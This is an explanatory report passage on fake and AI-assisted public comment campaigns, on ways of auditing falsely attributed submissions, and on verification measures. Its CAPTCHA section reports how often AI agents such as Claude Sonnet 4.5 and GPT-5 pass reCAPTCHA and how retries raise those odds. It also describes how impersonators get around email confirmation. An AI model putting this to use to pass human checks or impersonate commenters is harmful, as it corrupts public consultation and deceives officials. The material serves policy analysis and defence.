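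The platform was again CiviClick. Clevinger told Soraghan that a third party, which he would not name, had used it on Williams's behalf. "CiviClick does not run campaigns for anyone. We're a conduit," he said. But in the interview about California, published weeks earlier, he had said that "we" conducted the outreach, using the company's own database. CiviClick may offer some clients only the software and run full campaigns for others, but in that case Clevinger's claim that it runs none is wrong. Williams suggested that CiviClick could supply contact details for every sender, but Clevinger did not respond when Soraghan asked about that.

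On 28 August the board of four Republicans and three Democrats voted unanimously to ask federal regulators to deny the permit unless they resolved the board's safety and environmental concerns. Besse had doubted that he could find four votes. He and Martin both said the emails had damaged the company's credibility, though the resolution was based on other concerns, including the risk of laying the pipe beside three existing ones.

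Nothing about these emails suggests that a language model wrote them. CiviClick advertises that legislative staff are 86 percent less likely to flag the output of its AI message generator as form email. The commissioners recognised these emails as mass mail almost immediately, so whoever ran the campaign either did not use that tool or gained very little from it.

### Emails to Bay Area regulators

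Speak4, another platform that advertises AI, delivered emails for a Common Sense Coalition campaign to board members of the Bay Area Air District, which regulates air quality around San Francisco. The Bay Area Council, a business group whose members include Chevron and other oil companies, backs the coalition, according to Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026). The campaign called for the district to study the economic effects of its rules, which the law already requires.

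A watchdog group obtained 85 of the emails through a public records request. The San Francisco Chronicle's original report, *'This was forged'*, found at least 10 people who said they had never agreed to send them. The 85 emails are a small set and may not represent the whole campaign. As in Southern California, the evidence of AI use is the platform's advertising. The board still went ahead with its water heater rules in May 2026, according to *Bay Area Air District Stands Firm Against Fossil Fuel Industry Lies* (2026), a statement by Evergreen Action, which favoured the rules.

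### Sign-ins against a Washington State income tax

In early 2026 Washington's legislature considered a 9.9 percent tax on personal income above $1 million. Before a hearing, anyone can use an online form to "sign in" for or against a bill, with or without written testimony. The legislature publishes the names and tallies the positions. According to GeekWire's *Group alleges fake sign-ins used to pad apparent opposition*, the form had a CAPTCHA, a test meant to stop automated programs, but did not check that people were entering their own names.

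Opponents of the tax broke the record for sign-ins at the Senate hearing and again at the House hearing. Then supporters of the tax began finding their names on the opposing list. They included Senator Victoria Hunt, a sponsor of the bill, and a union official whose sign-in had arrived at 4:32 a.m. while he was asleep.

The figure of about 37,000 comes from Invest in Washington Now's *Millionaires Tax Supporters Say "CON" List Padded With Falsified Names, Identity Impersonations*. The group, which campaigned for the tax, counted 15,573 duplicates at the Senate hearing and 22,251 at the House hearing, and separately confirmed more than 100 impersonations. Techdirt's *37,000 Fake AI Comments Mysteriously Oppose Washington State's Effort* (2026) describes these duplicates as AI comments, although the passage it quotes describes only repeated names. Wilson (2026), in *Legislatures brace for onslaught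 of AI-generated comments*, also wrote that the campaign appeared to be the first driven by an AI-backed system. The published evidence is that some names appeared 50 or 100 times and that many sign-ins arrived seconds apart. This suggests a script, which could have filled in the forms without a language model.

A duplicate record isn't necessarily fake, since two people can share a name and one person can sign in twice. The Center Square reported the first official numbers, announced at the hearing by House Finance Committee chair April Berg, of more than 19,000 duplicate records and more than 200 people signed in without their knowledge. Berg told FOX 13 Seattle that her staff had found the duplicates with an ordinary text search (*WA lawmakers review duplicate sign-ons on millionaires tax bill*). Her Republican counterpart on the committee replied that more than 100,000 different people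 had still signed in against the bill.

Let's Go Washington, an opposition group that had urged people to sign in, said it had verified 101,062 of 115,028 opposing sign-ins in the House and 53,430 of 61,359 in the Senate. KVI (2026), a talk radio station sympathetic to the opponents, reported these figures without explaining the method. They leave about 22,000 sign-ins unverified.

A blogger who criticised lawmakers for ignoring the sign-ins also found irregularities among the sign-ins in favour of the tax. In Unmitigated Risk's *The Signal They Chose to Ignore*, he argued that genuine lists should contain some repeated names, just as a large enough group will include people who share a birthday. One overnight batch of 934 had no repeats, when he expected about 30. That estimate is uncertain because it depends heavily on how often people submit twice. A lack of repeats is still a useful warning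 sign for staff, because someone working from a cleaned list of names would also produce none.

The legislature adopted the tax, and opponents put its repeal on the November 2026 ballot. Voters kept the tax, and the repeal's backers conceded, as Bramwell reported in *Washington 'Millionaires Tax' is Upheld as Initiative 645 Fails* (2026). It was the first time since 1932 that Washington voters had backed an income tax, according to OPB's *Washington voters likely to keep 'millionaires tax' after election night returns* (2026).

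Fraud can't explain the gap between the sign-ins and the election. Subtracting every duplicate that the tax's supporters counted in the House would still leave more than 90,000 sign-ins against the bill, compared with fewer than 10,000 for it or marked "other". Opinion may have shifted over nine months of campaigning, but the simpler explanation is that the people who signed in were not a cross-section of voters, which would have been a problem even with a perfectly clean list. KUOW's *Supporters claim fraudulent sign-ins made Washington's proposed 'millionaire's tax' look unpopular* (2026) had noted before the hearing that sign-ins mostly measure how well groups organise their members.

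### Real supporters with AI help

The clearest recent case of AI-written submissions involves no allegation of fraud. In 2026 a go-kart track in Sydney, Australia, was at risk of losing its lease, and its operator appealed for help on social media. According to *Building the Canals Before the Flood* (Scully and Henderson, 2026), supporters used AI to send the city council 3,682 submissions, almost all in favour of the track. The council's previous record for a development application was 800. The operator boasted that the submissions came to 345,000 words and would take staff 45 days to read. They averaged only about 94 words each, so the burden came more from the number of people taking part than from the length of their submissions.

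Scully and Henderson, who work on public participation at the RadicalxChange Foundation, connect the case to what researchers at the Hertie School and elsewhere call "agentic flooding", a surge in requests to government as AI makes them easier to write. The council had thousands of real supporters to hear from, and checking their identities would not have reduced the amount of reading. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator, told Planning Magazine that commenting used to take some effort, which helped officials judge how much people cared. If AI removes that effort, officials also learn less from genuine submissions.

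### How these campaigns differ from 2017

The biggest change since 2017 is in whom the campaigns target. In 2017 the broadband industry wanted a large total to help justify the position of an FCC chairman who already agreed with it. The recent campaigns targeted divided boards and legislators, many of them elected, who may read an email as a message from someone who can vote them out. These campaigns also need far fewer messages. CiviClick's 20,000 emails would have been about 0.1 percent of the FCC's net neutrality docket, but the South Coast board usually received only a handful of comments.

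Language models' ability to vary wording has changed less than the publicity suggests. Analysts detected the templated comments of 2017 because the sentence structure stayed the same. A language model can also vary the structure, argument and personal details, so that method should work less well against it. But the North Carolina emails were nearly identical, and the Washington sign-ins needed no text. In all four American campaigns, officials or reporters learned of the false names from the people named.

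Local bodies also have much less capacity to investigate. New York's Attorney General spent almost four years on the FCC comments and could compel companies to produce records. In Southern California, the South Coast district's cybersecurity team wrote to a sample of senders, and in Forsyth County two commissioners answered their own email. Neither local body could examine a platform's consent records without the company's cooperation. The South Coast district told Planning Magazine that it was considering human verification for all submissions.

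People could check for their own names more easily where submissions were published. Washington publishes its sign-in lists, so Hunt and more than 100 others found their names within a few days of the first discoveries. The Bay Area emails went straight to board members, and the people named in them had no list to search until a watchdog group filed a records request.

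## Measuring how many submissions are falsely attributed

Denials from people who happen to find their names on a submission prove that some submissions are falsely attributed but give little idea of how many. An official with 20,000 letters on file needs to know whether 200 or 15,000 of them are.

The basic way to find out is to ask a sample of the people named:

1. Decide which submissions the audit covers, such as every email that one platform delivered about one rule.
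2. Draw a random sample, so that each submission has the same chance of selection.
3. Contact the people named, show them the text, and ask whether they sent it or agreed to it.
4. Calculate the share of those replying who deny it, with a margin of error.

If 400 people reply and 80 of them deny submitting the comment, the estimate is 20 percent, with a margin of about four points either way. That margin is for the usual 95 percent confidence level, which means that if someone repeated the audit many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the true share. With 400 replies, the margin is almost the same for a docket of 20 million comments as for one of 20,000.

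The margin of error accounts only for chance in which submissions are sampled. In audits of public comments, the bigger problems are usually people who forget what they signed, addresses that no longer work, and differences between people who answer and people who don't.

### GAO's survey of ten agencies

The broadest published audit is GAO's. In June 2019, GAO announced that it would email a two-question survey to more than 10,000 people whose comments it had drawn at random from federal rulemakings that took comments from 2013 to 2017 (GAO, 2019). The head of GAO called the survey unprecedented for the agency.

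GAO published the results in September 2021. It estimated that, depending on the agency, 48 to 87 percent of commenters with email addresses had made the comments attributed to them and 5 to 30 percent had not. The margins of error were nine percentage points or less.

At the agency where only 48 percent confirmed submitting the comments, no more than 30 percent denied it, so at least 22 percent did neither, probably because they could not remember. GAO asked about comments that were one and a half to more than six years old.

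FedScoop's *Senators call for new measures to validate online comments on agency proposals* describes the 5 to 30 percent as a share of the people who replied. GAO's summary does not give a response rate, but the margins of error suggest how low it could have been. In a simple random sample, about 120 replies are enough for a margin of nine points. If GAO divided its emails evenly, it sent about 1,000 per agency, so a response rate as low as 12 percent at the agency with the widest margin would fit the published figures.

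Some of the denials may also come from people who had given permission, because GAO asked whether they had submitted the comment. Someone who had let an advocacy group file a letter for them could truthfully answer no.

The survey's biggest limit is that it could not cover comments without an email address, which were most of the comments at eight of the ten agencies. Suppose an agency has 100,000 comments, 40,000 of them with addresses, and 20 percent of the people surveyed deny commenting. The estimate is 8,000 falsely attributed comments among the 40,000. The true total could be anywhere from 8,000 to 68,000, because the survey did not cover the other 60,000.

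GAO made ten recommendations for agencies to describe their comment data and its limitations to the public, and it has closed all ten as implemented. The FCC, for example, published a list of its data fields in 2023 that shows whether it verifies each one. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division now state on their websites that they do not independently verify commenters' identities. GAO did not recommend that agencies start checking identities, but Senators Rob Portman and Tom Carper, who had requested the survey, called for further efforts to validate them.

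### The Wall Street Journal's survey of the net neutrality docket

The Journal got a much higher figure from a single docket, the FCC's 2017 proceeding. Portman described its survey at an October 2019 hearing, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Review of E-Rulemaking Comment Systems* (2020). The newspaper took a random sample of 2,757 comments, and 72 percent of respondents said they had not submitted the comments under their names. Portman did not give a response rate.

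This is one of the few surveys that can be compared with a later investigation, in this case the New York Attorney General's. A survey could not have reached the commenters the California student invented, or most of the other 1.6 million fictitious names. That leaves the industry campaign's 8.5 million comments under real people's names and roughly four million others. So about 68 percent of the comments whose supposed authors could in principle answer were impersonations.

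The figures 68 and 72 are close partly by luck, since many of the stolen addresses were probably out of date and nobody knows who was likelier to reply. Still, the comparison suggests that a survey can detect large-scale impersonation of real people. It also shows that a survey will miss invented people, because they never answer.

GAO's result is harder to reconcile with the Journal's. The FCC was among GAO's ten agencies, and the 2017 docket supplied most of the comments the FCC received from 2013 to 2017. If GAO had sampled in proportion to the number of comments, the share of FCC respondents who denied submitting the comments in their names should have been much closer to 70 percent than to 30. GAO may have spread its sample across the FCC's smaller dockets. People may also have forgotten more by 2019, or impersonated people may have ignored GAO's email more often than the Journal's.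 GAO's summary does not show which of these explains the difference.

Officials should not treat either figure as a general rate. GAO averaged over many rulemakings, most of which presumably interested campaigners little, while the Journal chose one of the most heavily manipulated dockets on record.

### What the agencies themselves checked

On the day of the hearing, Senate investigators published a report. They had found comments on Regulations.gov submitted under stolen identities and asked a dozen agencies that use the site how they were responding. None reported taking steps to prevent such comments. Only the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reported flagging comments submitted under false identities for law enforcement.

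Portman told the hearing that thousands of comments carried stolen identities and that the victims had no way to get the comments removed. Some comments bore the names of Richard Nixon and Elvis Presley, and one contained the whole of *War and Peace*. Anyone can see that these are fake, but nobody reading a docket can tell when an ordinary name belongs to someone who never wrote the comment. Counting the obvious fakes therefore gives only a minimum.

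Agencies had a legal reason not to look further. Ashley Boizelle, then the FCC's deputy general counsel, told the senators that a rulemaking is not an opinion survey, "nor is a filer's identity generally critical to our analysis". This reasoning is fair for legal and technical arguments, but less convincing for comments that rely on the author's own experience.

Outsiders cannot easily do this audit for an agency. Seto Bagdoyan, who directed GAO's work on the subject, testified that some agencies post every duplicate comment, while others post one example and a total, or keep some comments in email archives. Practices differed even within a single docket. A researcher who samples from the public website may therefore miss most of a mass campaign without knowing it, whereas the agency can sample from the full file.

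### A cyberattack that did not happen

Officials can also make the opposite mistake and take real people for an attack. On 7 May 2017 the comedian John Oliver urged viewers of his HBO programme *Last Week Tonight* to file comments supporting net neutrality. The FCC's comment system then broke down. The agency publicly blamed distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which someone uses many computers to flood a site with requests until it can no longer respond.

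The FCC's inspector general rejected this account in a report released on 7 August 2018. Federal Times (2018) reported that the investigation found little to no evidence of an attack and considered Oliver's programme a more plausible cause of the delays. MediaPost quotes the inspector general's conclusion that the breakdown was not "the result of a DDoS attack".

The investigators looked for identical requests, identical user-agents (the labels browsers use to identify themselves to a site) and large waves of simultaneous activity, all possible signs of a coordinated attack. They found none, according to PC Gamer's *The DDoS attacks reported by the FCC last year didn't actually happen*. Eight days after the broadcast, the FBI had told the office that it had no intelligence suggesting a coordinated attack. The inspector general concluded that the likely cause was a "flash crowd", a sudden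 rush of real visitors, combined with flaws in the site's design. The FCC had also given members of Congress false information about its dealings with the FBI, according to Gizmodo.

This investigation examined web traffic, not the names on the comments. Its findings are compatible with the Attorney General's finding that most of the docket was fake. Oliver's viewers were real people using the website in May, and their comments went into the same docket as millions filed under invented or impersonated identities. A surge of traffic is a reason to sample the comments that arrived during it, but does not by itself show that they are false.

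### Five replies in Southern California

Takemura reported that staff at the South Coast air district contacted 172 people to check whether they had sent the gas appliance emails attributed to them. Only five replied, of whom three denied sending the emails and two confirmed it. That response rate, about 3 percent, was too low for the district to draw a conclusion about the whole batch.

Three denials out of five is 60 percent. With so few replies, the usual margin-of-error formula is unreliable, so statisticians use an exact interval, which here runs from about 15 to 95 percent. If the true share were at the lower limit, three or more denials out of five would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, and if it were at the upper limit, three or fewer would be equally rare.

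Even that assumes the five people who answered were typical of all 172. From the replies alone, the share of false letters could be anywhere from about 2 to 99 percent. It would be 3 in 172 if all 167 people who did not answer had sent their letters, and 170 in 172 if none of them had.

The same calculation works for any audit. If *r* is the response rate and *d* is the share of replies that are denials, the share of false submissions among everyone asked must lie between *r* × *d* and *r* × *d* + (1 − *r*). The gap is 1 − *r*, the share of people who did not answer, so only a higher response rate can narrow it.

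For a margin of error of five percentage points, the district would need about 385 replies by the standard formula (*n* = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05²). At its response rate of 2.9 percent, it would have to contact about 13,000 people, roughly two-thirds of everyone named on the emails. The table shows what it would learn if 60 percent of those replies were denials, compared with audits that got 385 replies from fewer people.

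| People asked | Replies | Response rate | Denials | Possible share of false emails among those asked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 172 (the actual check) | 5 | 3% | 3 | 2% to 99% |
| 13,200 | 385 | 3% | 231 | 2% to 99% |
| 1,000 | 385 | 39% | 231 | 23% to 85% |
| 481 | 385 | 80% | 231 | 48% to 68% |

Contacting 13,000 people would reduce the sampling error but not the uncertainty about non-response. The district would do better to put the same effort into getting answers from 500.

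The five replies are still some evidence. If only 5 percent of the emails had been false, and impersonated people were no more likely to reply than anyone else, the chance of three or more denials in five replies would be about 1 in 900. So either a substantial share of the emails was false or impersonated people were much more likely to reply. The district's executive officer told the board in March 2026 that the agency was considering a "more aggressive" check.

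Even if all five people had confirmed their letters, the exact confidence interval for the share of false emails would have run from 0 to 52 percent, too wide to show that false attribution is rare. Sixty confirmations and no denials would lower the upper limit to about 6 percent, again assuming that the people who answered were typical.

At least 10 people named on the 85 released Bay Area emails denied agreeing to them, so at least about 12 percent of those emails were falsely attributed, unless some of the ten had forgotten. The public figures do not include how many of the named people the reporters reached, so they cannot be used to calculate an upper limit.

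### Who chooses to reply

It is hard to predict which way non-response will bias an audit. People who learn that someone has used their name may be angry and reply at once, or they may delete the email because they have never heard of the rule or suspect a scam. Real commenters may be glad to confirm their views or may resent being asked.

The difference can be large. Suppose again that 60 percent of the replies are denials. If impersonated people were twice as likely to reply as real senders, the true share of false submissions would be 43 percent. If they were half as likely, it would be 75 percent.

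Pollsters usually deal with non-response by weighting. If young people reply less often, for example, each young person's answer counts for more. Auerbach (2025), in *How many federal employees are not satisfied*, shows how this can fail when what a survey measures also affects who takes part. His example is an annual survey of more than 1.7 million US federal employees. About a third responded in 2022, of whom 31 percent were not satisfied with their organisation. The official adjustment for agency, age, sex, location and other characteristics raised the figure to 34 percent.

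Auerbach looked instead at when people replied. Nearly 35 percent of the first respondents were dissatisfied, but by the end of the six weeks the share had fallen below 27 percent. The simplest explanation is that dissatisfied employees were about twice as likely as others to respond on any given day, so they made up a shrinking share of those who had not yet replied. On that assumption, only about 20 percent of all employees were dissatisfied, which means that weighting had moved the estimate in the wrong direction.

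An audit of comments has the same problem, since being impersonated may itself affect whether someone replies. Adjusting for age or county would not remove that effect. Staff can, however, record the date of each reply and check whether the share of denials changes over time. If the share falls steadily, impersonated people are probably replying sooner, and the overall figure is probably too high. Auerbach's method assumes that the difference in eagerness to reply between the two groups does not change abruptly. It also needs many replies, so it could not have helped with only five.

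### Making an audit credible

The least expensive way to improve these surveys is to send them sooner. The State Department surveys people who took part in its exchange programmes. It got a 62 percent response rate for a programme where it asked mainly about the past six years, and 18 percent for another where it went back 12 years. These were different programmes, so time may not explain the whole gap. The department also found that host families, who had been less involved than the participants, replied less readily. Someone who once clicked on a form letter was probably even less involved. An agency that asks within days of receiving a comment avoids much of the forgetting that affected GAO's survey, and it can use the answer before the rule is final.

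Staff should also try more than one channel. An email-only audit misses every comment filed without an email address, and the filer decides whether to supply one. Letters and phone calls can reach some of the people named on those comments, and one or two reminders will reach people who missed the first message. Staff should count bounced emails and returned letters separately from people who did not answer. A few bad addresses are normal because people move and make typos, but staff should look for the cause when half the addresses in a batch fail.

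Recipients also need to know that the message is genuine, because an unexpected email asking them to confirm personal details looks much like a scam. GAO announced its survey publicly before sending it and gave people a web page and an email address for questions.

The question should match the definition of false attribution. According to Government Technology, the South Coast staff asked people whether they had submitted a comment or authorised someone else to send one for them, which is better than asking only whether they submitted it. Showing people the exact text is even better, since they may have agreed to an opt-in as vague as the one Williams described in North Carolina.

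If a docket includes a suspicious batch, the auditors should sample that batch separately. If a campaign supplied 5 percent of the comments, a general sample of 400 would contain only about 20 from it. The auditors should also ask people outside the batch whether they wrote their comments. Some real commenters will forget or misread the question, so a 10 percent denial rate in the batch would be weak evidence of false attribution if 8 percent of ordinary commenters also denied writing theirs.

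The published result should include the number of people asked, the response rate, the number of confirmations, denials and uncertain answers, and how the auditors chose the sample. The South Coast figures are useful to outsiders because the district disclosed that it had contacted 172 people. Without that number, "three out of five people denied writing" would have sounded far more alarming.

An unanswered message is not a reason to discard a comment, because agencies must consider what a comment contains whether or not its author replies. An audit also estimates only the share of comments that are falsely attributed, and doesn't identify which of the unanswered ones are. Most rulemakings need no sampling. Dominic Mancini, then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told the senators that about 80 percent of proposed rules received ten or fewer comments. If something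 in one of those dockets looks wrong, staff can contact everyone named.

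## Checking people and software at the point of submission

Audits find false submissions after they arrive. Agencies can also try to block them as they come in, but they did little of this in 2019. Senate investigators found that October that no federal comment system used a CAPTCHA. Attachments also received little scrutiny, and some comments in the FCC's net neutrality docket contained viruses aimed at people who wanted to take part, according to Nextgov's *GSA, FCC Exploring New Ways to Combat Comment Bots and Abusers* (2019).

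The two best-known federal comment systems have since added CAPTCHAs. The General Services Administration (GSA) put Google's reCAPTCHA on the new Regulations.gov, launched in February 2021 (Huth, *Celebrating the 75th anniversary of the Administrative Procedure Act*, 2021). The FCC added a CAPTCHA to its Electronic Comment Filing System in April 2022 (Benton Institute, *FCC's Electronic Comment Filing System Undergoes Initial Upgrades*, 2022). Many agencies use neither system. Marcum and Paine count more than 200 agencies that take part in Regulations.gov and 129 that do not. Several of those 129, such as the SEC and the Federal Reserve Board, run their own systems.

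Human verification, such as a CAPTCHA, tests whether a person or a program is submitting. Identity verification tests whether the submitter is the person named, which neither Regulations.gov nor the FCC does for ordinary commenters. Congress has considered a bill, the Comment Integrity and Management Act (Congressional Record, 2024), that includes a provision on verifying electronic submissions. Stricter checks stop more abuse but also prevent more real people from submitting.

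### Rate limits and keyed bulk access

A rate limit caps how much one source can send in a given time. The site recognises the source by its internet address or by a key, a code issued to a registered user. In March 2018, Regulations.gov began to require approval for keys and allowed only one account per organisation, according to Sunlight Foundation's *In the wake of fraudulent comments, Regulations.gov revises API policy* (2018).

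The new site had a separate channel for bulk comments, the POST API, which let an advocacy group collect comments on its own web page and send them to Regulations.gov automatically. To get a key for posting, the group gave GSA its name, address, phone number and tax ID, which GSA used to check that the group existed. The group also certified that, to the best of its knowledge, the comments came from real persons, and that it would not file comments of its own under fictitious or misappropriated identities. GSA could disable the key of anyone who broke these terms.

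Each API key allowed 50 requests a minute and 500 an hour, which is 12,000 a day or 720,000 over a 60-day comment period. At that rate, the California student who filed 7.7 million comments in 2017 would have needed about 21 months. But the limit applied only to requests, and GSA's instructions include an example of one request with an attached file that holds five people's comments, so a group could submit many more than 500 names an hour.

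The certification was also weaker than it looks. Media Bridge, which uploaded 1.9 million comments to the FCC in 2017, could perhaps have signed it in good faith if its vendors had assured it that everyone had agreed. But the key did let GSA trace a false batch to the organisation that sent it, whereas journalists had to get that information from the FCC through records requests.

GSA closed the channel to outsiders on 8 August 2025. Its notice to key holders, quoted by the Center for Reproductive Rights (2025), made an exception only for "approved use cases by federal agencies". The Center had been urging supporters to comment on a Department of Veterans Affairs proposal about reproductive health services, and lost access in the middle of the comment period. It filed a records request, saying that GSA had not satisfactorily explained the closure. More than 120 groups asked for the channel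 to be reopened, according to Skerry's *No Comment*, an article for the advocacy group Public Citizen. People can still comment directly on the site, but Skerry argues that most do not know it exists and many find it hard to use.

EveryAction, a widely used advocacy platform, has adapted by showing supporters a prepared comment with a copy button and a link to the right page on Regulations.gov, where they paste and submit it themselves. Frontanes (2026), in *Regulations.gov Guided Copy/Paste Workflow Now Available*, warns customers that the new steps do not guarantee that a supporter submits the comment.

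The closure probably makes the 2017 method harder, since a company with a stolen list can no longer submit it in one automated stream. But it has a drawback even for an official who cares only about fraud. Comments pasted in by real supporters and by an impersonator now arrive through the same form, one at a time, with no registered organisation attached. Stricter rules for keyed access would have preserved the link to an organisation. GSA could, for example, have required key holders to record what each person saw and agreed to, and to produce that record on request.

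### CAPTCHAs and the software that passes them

The familiar CAPTCHA is a box marked "I'm not a robot", sometimes followed by a grid of pictures in which the visitor has to find the traffic lights. The service checks the browser's history, cookies and behaviour, and shows the pictures mainly when these leave doubt that the visitor is human. Other versions show the visitor nothing and give each transaction a token. Nextgov's *Fighting bots and comment spam* (2020) reported that Michael Fitzpatrick, Google's head of global regulatory affairs, recommended CAPTCHAs to agencies as a way to add friction "without pushing back against people who have less resources and sophistication". He added that the technology addressed only bots.

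reCAPTCHA does not guarantee that visitors are human. Huth, who then ran regulations management at GSA, wrote that it meant only "real people" could access the site, which was too strong in 2021 and is even less accurate now. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) used a fairly ordinary image-recognition model to solve every picture challenge they faced. They also found that the service relied heavily on cookies and browsing history, which a careful bot operator can supply.

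General-purpose AI agents can also pass CAPTCHAs. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo et al., 2025) tested agents on 20 types of puzzle. People solved 93 percent and the best agent 40 percent. Later in 2025, Roundtable, a company that sells tools for telling people from bots, tried three agents on reCAPTCHA. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60 percent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56 percent and GPT-5 28 percent. All three models have much stronger successors, so current agents probably pass more often.

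Even the lowest rate offers little protection if the software can try again. If each attempt is independent, an agent that passes 28 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of passing within three tries, and one that passes 60 percent of the time has a 94 percent chance. The service may treat the agent as more suspicious after each failure, which would lower both chances.

Campaigns can also pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, through commercial services that charge roughly one to three dollars per thousand. At three dollars, solving one for each of the 8.5 million comments in the industry's 2017 campaign would have cost about $25,000, out of a budget of $4.2 million. A CAPTCHA would have been a bigger obstacle to the student, who presumably had no budget.

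A CAPTCHA stops careless scripts and makes a large flood of submissions more expensive, but it doesn't verify names. Washington State's legislature had one on its sign-in form in 2026, and more than 200 people still found that they had been recorded on the income tax bill without their knowledge. A CAPTCHA also doesn't limit how many people a submitter can claim to represent. Until September 2026, someone who passed the test on Regulations.gov and attached a file could state that it represented up to 999,999 people, as Marcum and Haddad demonstrated.

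A check on the web form does not cover comments sent by email, which is how the campaigns in Southern California, the Bay Area and North Carolina all reached officials. The South Coast air district has considered human verification, but applying it to email would mean sending each correspondent to a web page or no longer taking comments by email.

People with impaired sight, hearing or cognition are the most likely to fail a CAPTCHA, though audio versions help some of them. A newer problem is that people may ask an AI assistant to fill in the form, because of a disability or for convenience. A CAPTCHA that worked perfectly would reject these comments, even though they are authorised and correctly attributed.

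### Confirmation emails

Many websites email a link to the address a visitor has given and hold the submission until someone clicks it. This confirms that the submitter can open that mailbox. For comment processes, its most useful feature is that it can warn victims of impersonation. The comments Media Bridge uploaded to the FCC included real people's email addresses. If the FCC had held each comment until the owner of the address clicked the link, most would have stayed out of the docket, and many of the people named would have learned in June 2017 that their names were being used, instead of two years later from a reporter.

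An impersonator can get around email confirmation by pairing a stolen name with a mailbox of their own. Throwaway addresses make this easy, and a script can open the messages and click the links. Blocking known disposable domains helps for a while. A list of ten would have caught the eight million or more FakeMailGenerator comments in the FCC's docket, though the filer could have switched to other domains once the first comments were rejected. Email confirmation also excludes people without email and loses some real supporters who miss or ignore the message.

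Neither federal system has worked this way, although both send emails that look similar. Commenters on Regulations.gov can tick a box to receive a confirmation message and a tracking number, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator. The FCC also described its "email confirmation" as a tick-box. These emails are receipts, so the comment stands whether or not anyone opens them, and someone filing in another person's name will not ask for one.

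To sign a petition on the UK Parliament's site, a person gives a name, email address and postcode, and states that they are a British citizen or UK resident. The signature counts only after the person clicks a link in an email. The site uses the postcodes to publish a map of signatures by constituency, but nobody checks that signers live at the postcodes they give.

The most serious known attack on the site came in June 2016, after the referendum on leaving the European Union, when a petition for a second vote collected millions of signatures in a few days. The House of Commons Petitions Committee announced the removal of about 77,000 signatures that appeared to be fraudulent. Some 39,000 signatures were listed as coming from Vatican City, which has fewer than a thousand residents. Email confirmation had not kept the fraudulent signatures out, and staff caught them because the locations were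 implausible. Scripts that spread signatures across British constituencies in proportion to population would have been much harder to detect.

The removals made no practical difference in that case, because they came to about 2 percent of the final total and the petition had many times the 100,000 signatures needed for a possible debate. Removals matter more for a petition that has only just passed a threshold. Parliament can tolerate a fairly light check partly because a petition can obtain at most a reply and a debate.

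### Matching names to records

A site can compare the name and address on a submission with an outside record, such as an electoral roll or a commercial database. This stops submissions from invented people. The student's made-up addresses would have failed this check immediately.

Matching commenters' details against a database does not stop impersonation, since the stolen records behind the industry's comments would have matched. It also fails people who have moved recently, have no fixed address or appear in the database under another spelling. On a federal proposal, it would wrongly exclude foreigners and others who are on no US register, since the law allows "interested persons" to comment without requiring them to be citizens.

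Regulations.gov attempts none of these checks. Its bulk channel checked only the format of entries. Individuals had to give a first and a last name of up to 25 characters each, and the system rejected emojis, but it would have accepted a fake name such as "Mickey Mouse".

The European Citizens' Initiative relies on matching far more heavily, because a million valid signatures oblige the European Commission to respond. Under the 2019 regulation that governs initiatives, organisers collect the signatures and then send them to the authorities of each member state for checking:

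1. The signer provides the details that their country requires. Germans give an address and date of birth, while Poles and Spaniards give the number of an identity document or a personal number.
2. When collection ends, the organisers send each country the signatures of its own nationals.
3. The national authority has three months to check them against its records, and may do so by random sample.
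4. It certifies how many are valid, and only those count towards the million and the national minimums.

Official verification removes many signatures. *Stop Destroying Videogames*, an initiative against publishers that disable games people have bought, collected about 1.45 million signatures, of which the authorities certified about 1.29 million and rejected 11 percent. The rejected signatures were not necessarily fraudulent, since mistyped numbers and old addresses also fail the check. At the same rejection rate, organisers would need to collect about 1.12 million signatures to have one million certified.

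The system works because someone who copies names and street addresses still lacks the document numbers or dates of birth. Each large data breach weakens this protection. Signers also give up some privacy because they have to trust the organisers of a political campaign with their identity details. National authorities have to do months of work that few US agencies could take on for a comment docket.

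### Government logins and electronic identity

E Pluribus Unum's *The FCC Should Avoid Regulatory CAPTCHA* (2018) urged the FCC to aim "much higher" than a CAPTCHA and proposed Login.gov, the shared login for many federal services, as one possibility. Its effect would depend on how the agency set it up. A basic Login.gov account requires an email address and a second factor, such as a code sent to a phone. That makes mass registration harder, but the account holder can still type any name into a comment form. For services that need stronger checks, Login.gov also verifies identity, using a document such as a driving licence and a Social Security number.

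The full check would stop nearly all the impersonation described so far, because an impersonator would need each victim's documents or control of their account. The check would also shut out people without suitable documents, most foreigners, and anyone unwilling to let the government connect their views to their legal identity. Many people willing to spend two minutes on a comment would probably not spend fifteen proving who they are.

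Countries with a national electronic identity can verify signers with much less effort on the signer's part. In Finland, a citizens' initiative goes to parliament if 50,000 eligible voters support it within six months. Supporters who sign online identify themselves with their online banking codes or a mobile certificate. The site receives a verified identity instead of details the visitor types, and can refuse a second signature from the same person. The population register authority checks the statements of support before the initiative reaches parliament. People may also sign on paper, which matters for those without a Finnish bank account.

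Electronic identification suits petitions better than comments. Only voters may support a Finnish initiative, and each may sign once, so officials need to know who signed. A rulemaking agency wants an engineer's report about a valve whether or not the engineer can vote. The United States also has no equivalent of the bank login that nearly every Finnish adult uses. And an electronic identity does not show that the signer wrote the text or cared about it.

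### Proving personhood without a name

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposes limiting each person to one voice without asking for names, using a digital credential that proves only that its holder is a real person. An issuer must give each eligible person at most one credential, and nobody must be able to use it to trace what the holder does, even if the issuer and the websites pool their records.

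A comment system could use one as follows:

1. A person visits an issuer, for instance a government office, which checks that they are real and have no credential yet.
2. The person's phone creates a secret number, *s*. The issuer signs a sealed version of it without seeing the number itself.
3. When the person comments on docket *d*, the phone computes a code *N* = *H*(*s*, *d*), where *H* is a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse.
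4. The phone sends *N* with a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that *N* comes from a secret some issuer has signed, which does not disclose the secret.

If the same person comments twice on one docket, both comments carry the same *N*, so the agency counts one person without ever learning who it is. On another docket *d* is different, so *N* is too, and nobody can connect that person's comments across the two dockets.

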